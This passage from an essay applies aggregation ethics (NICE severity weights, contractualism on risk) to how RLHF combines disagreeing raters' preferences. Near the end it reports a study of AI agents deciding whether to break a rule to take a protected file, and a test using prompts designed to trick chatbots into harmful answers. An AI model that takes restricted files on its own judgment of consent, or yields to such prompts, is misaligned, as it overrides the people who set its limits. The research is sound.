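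The plan still needed federal approval, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused it in August 1992. According to HHS's *Medicaid* (1992), a set of papers on the refusal, the main reason was that the plan would have discriminated against disabled people. The ranking relied partly on judgments about quality of life, which can put disabled patients at a disadvantage. Suppose two people will die without surgery, and each would live another 20 years with it. If one would be in full health and the other has a lasting disability scored at 0.7, saving the first produces 20 QALYs and saving the second only 14. Every QALY counts equally, but both patients stand to lose the rest of their lives, and the disabled patient could fairly say that her interest in staying alive counts for less. Officials could count every year of life saved as a full year, but a treatment that saved her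 life and cured her disability would then score no higher than one that only saved her life.

Critics also complained that Oregon was rationing care only for the poor. The state replied, in effect, that it was using the savings to insure more people, whereas other states removed people from Medicaid altogether. HHS pointed out that some disabled or chronically ill people already covered would lose care. Whether that gave them a special complaint depends on whether losses should be measured against the care they already had. Oregon revised the list again and later put the plan into effect.

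### England's severity weights

NICE tells its committees to count all quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) equally by default (NICE, 2022, last updated March 2026). Since April 2026, it has normally judged new medicines against a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained (NICE, 2026). The upper end used to be £30,000. NICE expects the change to add three to five medicines a year to the 70 or so it already recommends.

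The range exists because money spent on a new drug can't be spent on other patients. If the health service could gain a QALY elsewhere for £35,000, a drug that costs more than that per QALY makes the population less healthy overall. NICE admits it doesn't know enough about other care to set an exact limit.

NICE departs from the sum rule when a disease is severe. It measures severity by the QALYs patients can expect to lose under current treatment, compared with other people of the same age and sex. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs lost, and the proportional shortfall is that number as a share of the QALYs they would otherwise have had.

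| Weight for each QALY | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 or more |

A committee uses whichever shortfall gives the higher weight. Patients who could have expected 20 QALYs but will get 2 have a proportional shortfall of 0.9 and an absolute shortfall of 18, so their weight is 1.7. Older patients who could have expected 6 QALYs but will get 0.6 have the same proportional shortfall but an absolute shortfall of only 5.4, so their weight is 1.2.

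*NICE's new methods*, a critique of the rules NICE introduced in 2022, treats the weights as higher price limits. The top of the current range, £35,000 per QALY, becomes £42,000 at a weight of 1.2 and £59,500 at 1.7. Suppose a drug for a very severe disease costs £50,000 and produces 1 QALY. At £35,000 per QALY, the same money would produce about 1.43 QALYs elsewhere, so buying the drug leaves the population with 0.43 fewer QALYs. With the higher weight, the drug's 1 QALY counts as 1.7, which is more than the 1.43 forgone. NICE openly accepts this result and says there is an ethical reason to value these patients' gains more.

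The weights resemble prioritarian ones, but they depend only on future health. An 85-year-old about to lose all of her remaining 4 QALYs gets the highest weight. A 25-year-old who has been in pain since childhood, and will keep most of his future health, gets no extra weight. A prioritarian who looks at whole lives would probably put him first.

NICE also still adds up gains across patients, as prioritarians do. The patient who needs the £30,000 operation has a shortfall of 20 QALYs, so her gain now counts as 34 QALYs, more than the 30 from spending the same money on the cream. But if the price of the cream falls to £8 a tube, £30,000 spent on it buys 37.5 QALYs, and the cream again takes priority.

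The weights also reflect a limit on spending, and only partly a view about how much priority the severely ill deserve. A NICE board paper explains that NICE designed them to cost no more overall than the rule for end-of-life treatments they replaced. OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, a survey by a health economics research group, found that the public would start giving priority at lower levels of severity than NICE does. In a public dialogue that The Social Agency ran for NICE, participants' views shifted once they learned what care other patients would lose. People can evidently agree that severity matters and still disagree about how to weight it, much as the student groups agreed on an income floor but not on its height.

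For very rare diseases, NICE uses a basic limit of £100,000 per QALY and a weight that depends on how much each patient gains. The weight is 1 for a gain of up to 10 QALYs and rises to 3 for a gain of 30 or more. A treatment that gives one patient 30 QALYs therefore counts as 90 QALYs, while one that gives 30 patients 1 QALY each counts as 30. NICE says its higher limits reflect how hard it is to develop and test medicines for so few patients, but the weight also favors large benefits to individual patients. Neither the sum rule nor ordinary prioritarianism does this when everyone starts equally badly off.

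### A drug that helps a million people and kills one

All these calculations use averages, which don't show who gains and who loses. Suppose a million people have a mild illness that lowers their quality of life by a tenth for two days. A drug that prevents the illness would give each person the equivalent of about 4.8 hours of healthy life, but it also has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each of them, and a death would lose 40 QALYs. The total benefit is about 548 QALYs and the expected loss is 40, so the drug is justified under the sum rule. Under that rule, "best for everyone" means the most good for all of them taken together.

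Contractualists compare people's claims one at a time, and their answer depends on when they make the comparison. Ex ante, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 40 years is an expected loss of about 21 minutes for each person. The drug still gives everyone an expected net gain of about four and a half hours, so nobody has a reason to object to it beforehand. "Best for everyone" in this sense means the best prospects for each person. Ex post, someone may lose 40 years to spare other people two days of mild illness, and none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as hers. If contractualists compare claims at this point, "best for everyone" means a result that we could defend to each person, including whoever does worst.

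If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is about 63 percent, so there may be no deaths. But if ten million people take the drug, at least one death is practically certain.

The ex post view seems to forbid too much, even driving to a party, since some drivers across a country will kill someone. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that if we extended the principles that truly avoid aggregation from a few odd cases to ordinary risky conduct, "they would rule out all action." A defender can reply that banning ambulances or vaccines would also kill people, who would have equally strong complaints. That reply covers many useful activities, but not a drug for a two-day illness or a drive to a party.

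The ex ante view has the opposite problem, since it may turn into the sum rule. If everyone faces the same risks and benefits, each person's expected gain is the expected total divided by the number of people, so whatever produces the largest expected total also gives each person the best prospects. James (2012) presents this as a dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. Ex post objections make most public policy hard to justify, but if we allow only ex ante ones, it becomes unclear how contractualism differs from adding up costs and benefits.

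### Known and unknown victims

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view, and his vaccine cases show where it differs from the sum rule. A virus will kill a million children unless they all receive the same vaccine. Suppose a healthy life contains 60 QALYs and a lasting limp takes away 3:

| Vaccine | Result | Each child's prospects | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
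| 1 | Every child survives with a limp | 57 | 57 million |
| 2 | Each child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and is otherwise unharmed | 59.94 | 59.94 million |
| 3 | 1,000 children whom doctors can already identify die, and the rest are unharmed | 0 for the 1,000, 60 for the others | 59.94 million |

The sum rule ranks vaccines 2 and 3 equally and puts both above vaccine 1. The ex post view puts vaccine 1 first, because a limp is a much smaller loss than death. Frick's view ranks vaccine 2 above vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 above vaccine 3. A parent who cared only about her own child would choose vaccine 2, whichever child was hers, but the parents of the 1,000 would not choose vaccine 3 on those grounds.

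This captures something many people believe about sacrificing known individuals. But vaccines 2 and 3 lead to about the same number of deaths, and critics ask why it should matter so much whether anyone knows who will die. Suppose vaccine 2 fails in children with a certain gene, and a free blood test would identify them. If the government runs the test, Frick's comparison requires it to use vaccine 1, and every child survives with a limp. Without the test, it may use vaccine 2. Each child's prospects are better without the test (59.94 against 57), so the ex ante view seems to favor not testing. But it would be very hard to tell a dead child's parents that the government refused a free test because the result would have obliged it to save their child.

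Another objection to the ex ante view is that it gives identified people too much priority. A summary of Emma Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* describes a choice between saving Bernard from certain death and vaccinating many people who each face a small risk. The ex ante view favors saving Bernard, while the ex post view ranks the two options equally. The ex ante view could still favor him even if vaccination would save far more people on average, because no one else's risk is as great as his.

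The same tension arises in preventive medicine. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose noticed that a small reduction in risk for a whole population can save more lives than a large one for the few people most at risk. Suppose screening removes a 10 percent risk of death for each of 100 people, while a change to the food supply removes a 1 in 10,000 risk for each of a million others. Screening saves 10 lives on average, and the change to food saves 100. If only the strongest ex ante claim matters, screening comes first. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) thinks the ex ante view fits our intuitions in many such cases but perhaps can't fit all of them. Frick doesn't treat it as the whole of morality, so he can let other reasons, such as the number of lives at stake, count against it. That makes his position more believable, but those reasons then decide some of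 the cases he hoped to decide without adding up benefits across people.

The ex ante view also needs a way to protect Scanlon's technician. If each of the ten million viewers had an equal chance of being the person in the transmitter room, the risk of losing 100 points would lower each viewer's expected well-being by 0.00001 points, while an uninterrupted match would raise it by 0.001. So a policy of never interrupting a match would improve everyone's prospects. To avoid this result, Frick divides a policy into steps and requires each step to be justifiable when someone takes it. When the colleagues decide to leave the technician in pain, they know who he is and can't justify the decision to him. The drug passes this test because, on the evidence available at the time, each dose is good for the person who takes it.

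Judging a policy one step at a time can rule out a policy that everyone wanted. Suppose a mining company can spend its whole safety budget on stronger tunnels, or keep half of it to rescue anyone who gets trapped. Every miner might be safer with the stronger tunnels, and would agree beforehand to go without rescues. But once a particular miner is trapped, the company can't justify leaving him there, so it can't keep to the agreed policy.

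Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the ex ante view has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge risks ex post instead. Contractualists would then have to explain why everyday risky activities, such as driving to a party, are permissible.

### Different models for different risks

Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, thinks both sides wrongly assume that one model of risk must fit every case. He would judge a choice ex post if people's claims conflict when someone has to act and nobody has a duty to waive their claim, and ex ante if their claims align. In the published version, Walen also uses the ex ante model when claims come close enough to aligning that one group ought to waive theirs for the sake of the others.

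This gives plausible answers in the cases above. Everyone offered the drug has the same reason to want it, so their claims align. The 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 can't protect have a claim to vaccine 1 that conflicts with everyone else's, and it would be outrageous to say they ought to give up their lives to spare other children a limp.

Walen also distinguishes two things a policymaker might be doing. A regulator who allows patients to buy a slightly risky drug may only be confirming that each of them is free to take it, in which case Walen thinks she needs no separate social view of the risk. Or she may be dealing with a problem created by many people's choices, as when each patient has good reason to take an antibiotic for a minor infection, but widespread use breeds resistant bacteria that will kill somebody else. If she restricts antibiotics, she is performing an act of her own, and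 has to ask whether the claims of the people it affects conflict when she acts.

On this approach, "best for everyone" means the best prospects for each person when their interests agree, and a result we can defend to each person when they conflict. The approach is weakest in its duty to waive. Suppose a few of the million patients have a condition that raises their risk from the drug to one in 50,000, and doctors can offer it only to everyone or to no one. These patients' expected loss is now about seven hours, more than the 4.8 hours they would gain. Whether they should accept a net expected loss of about two hours so that nearly a million people can have a net expected gain depends on how much one person must give up for small benefits to many others. Supporters and opponents of adding disagreed about this from the start.

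## AI systems trained on many people's judgments

NICE publishes the weights it uses to combine different patients' gains. Companies that train AI systems on people's judgments also combine the interests of people who disagree, but the rule they use is implicit in the training method. That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading AI companies use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). It has three steps:

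1. A language model that has already learned to write produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Many people do this for many requests.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score. They adjust the scores until they predict people's choices as well as possible.
3. They train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

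The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer P has a score of r<sub>P</sub> and answer Q has a score of r<sub>Q</sub>, the predicted chance that a person picks P is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>P</sub> − r<sub>Q</sub>)</sup>)

If the two options have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If P's score is 1 higher, it predicts that 73 percent of people will pick P, and if P's score is 2 higher, 88 percent. The formula uses the same scores for everyone, so it treats disagreement as noise around a single right answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people really do disagree, fitting the scores also determines whose view prevails.

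### Sixty small gains and forty large losses

Suppose 60 people would each be 1 point of well-being better off with answer P than with answer Q, and another 40 would each be 10 points worse off. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, P wins 60 percent of the comparisons. In the scores that best fit these results, P is ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But total well-being is 340 points lower with P than with Q (60 − 400).

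When there are two answers, the training works like the headcount rule, because each comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much is at stake.

The third step can turn this modest lead into near certainty. Suppose the language model was equally likely to give either answer before this training. Afterward, it might give P as its answer 60 percent of the time if developers push it toward high scores with a strength of 1, 88 percent with a strength of 5, and 98 percent with a strength of 10. At a strength of 10, the 40 people who objected to P would almost never get Q.

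The example assumes that people judge answers by their own interests. A rater who tries to be impartial might choose Q even though P is slightly better for her. But impartial raters can disagree too, since some may add up gains and losses while others count how many people gain. Training then combines their moral views in the same way, by how many raters hold each one.

When people make mistakes, their choices carry a little information about the stakes. People who gain only 1 point may sometimes fail to notice which answer is better for them, while people who lose 10 points will hardly ever miss it. If the 60 pick P only 73 percent of the time and the 40 practically never do, P wins about 44 percent of comparisons, and the scores favor Q by 0.25. If the 60 pick P 99 percent of the time, the scores favor P by 0.38. The training reaches the better result here, Q, only if the 60 overlook their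 small gain often enough to pick P less than about 83 percent of the time. Losses of 10 and 1,000 also lead to nearly the same scores, since people facing either will nearly always reject P.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains a chatbot that advises high school students about college, and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read something else. If they make up 80 percent of the customers, leaving the information out scores higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. This saves the richer students a few seconds of reading, but some of the poorer ones may never find out how they could afford college.

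### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there are more than two answers, the training ranks them by Borda count rather than by simple majority. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and the candidates are then ordered by total points. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets none. This gives the same result as ordering the candidates by the average share of voters who prefer them to each of the others.

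The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. When the scores fit the choices as well as possible, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every rival. So ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate, which is the Borda order.

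Suppose 51 people rank three answers P, Q, R, and the other 49 rank them Q, R, P:

| Answer | Win rates against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| P | 51% against Q, 51% against R | 51% |
| Q | 49% against P, 100% against R | 74.5% |
| R | 49% against P, 0% against Q | 24.5% |

Answer P beats each rival by a majority, but answer Q gets the highest Borda count score because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favors widely acceptable answers over those with strong but narrower support. That helps a group find a compromise, though critics think it rewards blandness.

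Q wins only because R is there. If people compared just P and Q, P would win. The ranking of two answers therefore depends on a third, which violates Arrow's independence condition. This dependence also gives people a reason to lie. If the 51 people who favor P pretended to prefer R to Q, the averages would be 51 percent for P, 50 percent for R and 49 percent for Q, and P would win.

In the five-person example, X beats both Y and Z by 3 votes to 2, and Z beats Y by 4 to 1. X and Z therefore have an average win rate of 60 percent each, and Y has 30 percent. So the fitted scores rank Y last, although it has the largest total. They also tie X with Z, although X is the only policy that lowers the total.

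Many developers also simplify the data before fitting the scores by keeping only the majority's choice in each comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that this produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. X wins two, Z wins one and Y wins none, so this seemingly routine step breaks the tie in favor of X, the policy under which E loses 10 points.

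### Conditions from voting theory

One response to these problems is to list conditions that any fair voting rule should meet and check whether the training meets them. People with different moral criteria can often accept this approach because it doesn't start from a view about how to add up benefits.

One such condition is that near-copies of an option shouldn't change the result. This matters more here than in an ordinary election because a language model can easily produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the options include a reworded copy of Y. Z's average win rate rises to 67 percent, because it easily beats both versions of Y, while X's stays at 60 percent, so Z wins. If the options instead include a reworded copy of Z, Z's average falls to 57 percent and X wins.

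Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors. It works, but it requires a definition of how similar two answers are. Two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" give opposite advice, yet under a careless definition they would count as copies because their wording is nearly identical.

Another condition is unanimity, which requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Borda count meets this condition, but real reward models can violate it because they can't score each answer separately and have to rely on general features. As a crude example, suppose a reward model scores answers only by length. Everyone likes a detailed 200-word answer best, and prefers a clear 100-word answer to the same answer padded to 110 words. The best fit is to score longer answers higher, since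 this correctly predicts both comparisons with the 200-word answer. The model then ranks the padded answer above the clear one, even though everyone prefers the clear one.

Real reward models use far richer features, and Halpern and colleagues don't expect perfect agreement among raters to be common. The result still shows that a fair voting rule is not enough if the reward model only approximates it.

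### How much average well-being the training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, start instead from a moral criterion, the highest possible average utility, and ask how far training falls short of it. For a fixed group of people, maximizing average utility is the same as following the sum rule. The paper defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average to the average the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the benefit they could have had.

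They assume that each person's utility from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose more reliably when more is at stake. A number β measures how reliable they are:

| β | Chance of picking the better answer when it is worth 1 and the other 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty for drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
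| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The middle column is for the case where each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers. The possible loss grows as people choose more reliably, because their choices then give less information about how much better one answer is than another. Someone who always picks the better answer gives the same response whether it is slightly or vastly better.

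For example, suppose 20 people get 1 point each from answer A and nothing from answer B, while 80 people get a tenth of a point each from B and nothing from A. When β is 5, the 20 pick A about 99 percent of the time. The 80 care less and pick B only about 62 percent of the time. A therefore wins almost exactly half of all comparisons, and the two answers get nearly the same score, even though A gives people 20 points in total and B gives them 8.

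A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, has the best guarantee. It trains the language model without scores, so that people will choose its answers at least half the time against those of any rival model. If majority preferences form a cycle, the model mixes its answers. If one answer beats all the others, the model always gives that answer, so among the five people it would choose X. Average well-being under X is 19.6, or 84 percent of the 23.2 under Y, so the distortion counts as small. That comparison of averages doesn't address an objection to what X does to E.

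When Gölz and colleagues included the penalty for drifting, RLHF looked much worse than Nash learning, and its distortion could grow exponentially with β. In their example, people mostly compare each of two answers, *a* and *b*, with a third answer that the language model almost never gives. The scores for *a* and *b* then reflect how each does against the third answer, and can rank *a* and *b* in the wrong order. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model tends to give. They find that without it, a version of RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

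The reply makes RLHF look more reasonable, but the best possible guarantee is still weak. When β is 10, even the best method might give people only a fifth of the average benefit they could have had.

To do better, developers need more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under certain assumptions, to work out how strongly different kinds of people feel. Other researchers ask people to pick the best of three answers, or measure how long they take to decide. This information would also let developers use criteria other than the sum rule. Suppose one answer gives everyone 2 points, and another gives half of them 3 points and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first. With only one comparison per person, a developer can't tell which answer is the more equal one.

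### Helping the worst-served group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) adopt a version of maximin. They sort the comparisons into groups with similar preferences, fit a separate reward model to each group, and train the language model to maximize the reward of the worst-served group. They tested this on two language models, GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B, and report that it worked well when people's preferences were diverse.

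If we use the true gains and losses, this approach rules out P, because P leaves the 40 people with −10 and Q leaves nobody below 0. It may also match what many people want from an AI system, since most of Weidinger's participants behind a veil of ignorance chose the assistant that helped the worst off.

But the developers don't know the true gains and losses. They have only each group's comparisons, which don't determine the zero point of that group's scores, because adding 5 to all of them predicts the same choices. Suppose the first group scores P at 1 and Q at 0, and the second scores P at 0 and Q at 1. The two answers tie under maximin. If we add 5 to both of the second group's scores, the first group is worst served under either answer, so P wins because that group scores it higher. To apply maximin, as with any rule that favors the worst off, developers first have to compare different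 people's well-being.

Maximin also ignores the size of each group, so a few people with a minor objection could decide what millions get. *MPO* (2025) also describes the training as unstable, because the goals compete, and computationally demanding, because it requires several reward models.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a related method that doesn't sort people into groups. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer, and a wide range suggests that people disagree about it or judged it by different standards. Developers can then choose answers whose low estimates are still good. The researchers tested this on data in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They also used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and checked how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one:

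| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained only on harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, using low estimates | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model scored 2 percentage points lower on helpfulness and had roughly half as many failures. This result measures how a trained system weighs one kind of benefit against one kind of harm, and it shows that the weighing depends on how developers combine the ratings as well as on what the raters think. But this kind of caution gives a lot of power to whoever objects most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

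Developers can also train several models for different groups, show users a range of views, or adapt the system to each user, rather than look for one answer that suits everyone. This works well when people want different styles of writing, but it doesn't help when the answer given to one person affects someone else. If P harms the 40 because of what the 60 do with it, giving each user the answer they prefer doesn't prevent the harm.

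### Principles that people could agree on

All these methods start from what people prefer. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that developers should instead start from what they can justify to the people an AI system affects. They criticize two common goals, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Neither gives enough guidance when a system deals with parties who want different things. An answer can be helpful to the 60 and harmful to the 40, and the word "harmless" doesn't settle how much harm is too much.

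A written list of principles has the same difficulty. In Constitutional AI, a language model criticizes and revises its own answers using a document its developers have written. Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody still has to combine people's views about what belongs in the document, and that applying it requires discretion when its principles conflict.

Gabriel proposes that AI systems follow principles produced by a fair process. This suits a society whose members disagree about values, and different processes could produce different principles for, say, a medical assistant and a hiring tool. But the dispute then becomes which process is fair. A majority vote among the 100 people might approve P, while giving each person a veto would block it, and both processes treat everyone alike. Until someone specifies what makes a process fair, the proposal doesn't determine which answer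 the system should give.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that an AI system should approximate the agreement that the affected people would reach if they could bargain with full information. In their formal version, the best agreement is the one with the largest Nash product, which is everyone's gains compared with having no agreement, multiplied together. For the same total gain, the product is larger when the gains are spread more evenly, since two gains of 2 multiply to 4, while gains of 3 and 1 multiply to 3.

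In the five-person example, the losers would again refuse X and Y. Z's product is zero, the same as doing nothing, because A, B and C gain nothing from it. If lotteries are possible, the largest product comes from roughly an 80 percent chance of Z, 15 percent of X and 5 percent of Y. All five then expect to gain, although B and C expect only a quarter of a point each.

As in any bargain, the outcome depends on the starting point. If the system already gives answer P, the 60 can refuse to switch to Q, and the 40 keep losing 10 points each. Levine and colleagues say that contractualism prevents one party from simply imposing its view on others, but here the 60 can impose theirs by refusing to change. The researchers also allow other versions of the criterion, including Scanlon's, which would let the 40 complain about P whichever answer came first.

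### Simulated bargaining

Real negotiation is slow, and simulating it takes a lot of computing. Levine and colleagues therefore want AI systems to use less demanding methods when they are good enough, such as following an established rule or adding up everyone's welfare with equal weights. Someone can thus hold a contractualist criterion and still use the sum rule as a procedure.

They tested this idea on 240 cases in which an AI agent must decide whether to break a rule. In one type of case, the agent needs a protected file from a research partner it can't reach. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule would bring a small benefit, and only to the rule-breaker. In the 120 hard cases, it would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule protects. The researchers gave four language models different instructions:

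- Models told to apply rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones, but used little computing.
- Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right and used the most computing.
- Models told to choose between the two methods came close to the accuracy of simulated bargaining at a lower cost.
- Models asked for a decision without further guidance were fairly accurate, but noticeably less so on the hard cases.

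"Right" here means matching the researchers' own answers, which they based on mutual benefit. The experiment shows that models can apply this criterion when told to, and that their judgments partly match it even when they aren't. It is weaker evidence about how models handle conflicts like P and Q, because everybody gains in the hard cases, so a model that adds up benefits and a model that looks for agreement would usually both break the rule.

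Predicting consent is also different from obtaining it. If the research partner later says she would never have shared the file, the agent has broken the rule without her agreement, however careful its simulation was. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) compares such simulations with the view of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people must be able to argue for themselves about norms that affect them. It cites research finding that language models still fall short when they stand in for people debating contested moral questions. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest basing the approach on impartial deliberation instead of bargaining. This would make the outcome depend less on who benefits from the present arrangement, but the system would have to decide what an impartial person would say about P and Q. That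 is easy when the totals are 60 and −400, but harder if each of the 40 loses only 1.6 points. More people then gain under P, but Q's total is 4 points higher, and the people whose judgments trained the system may disagree about which of these matters.
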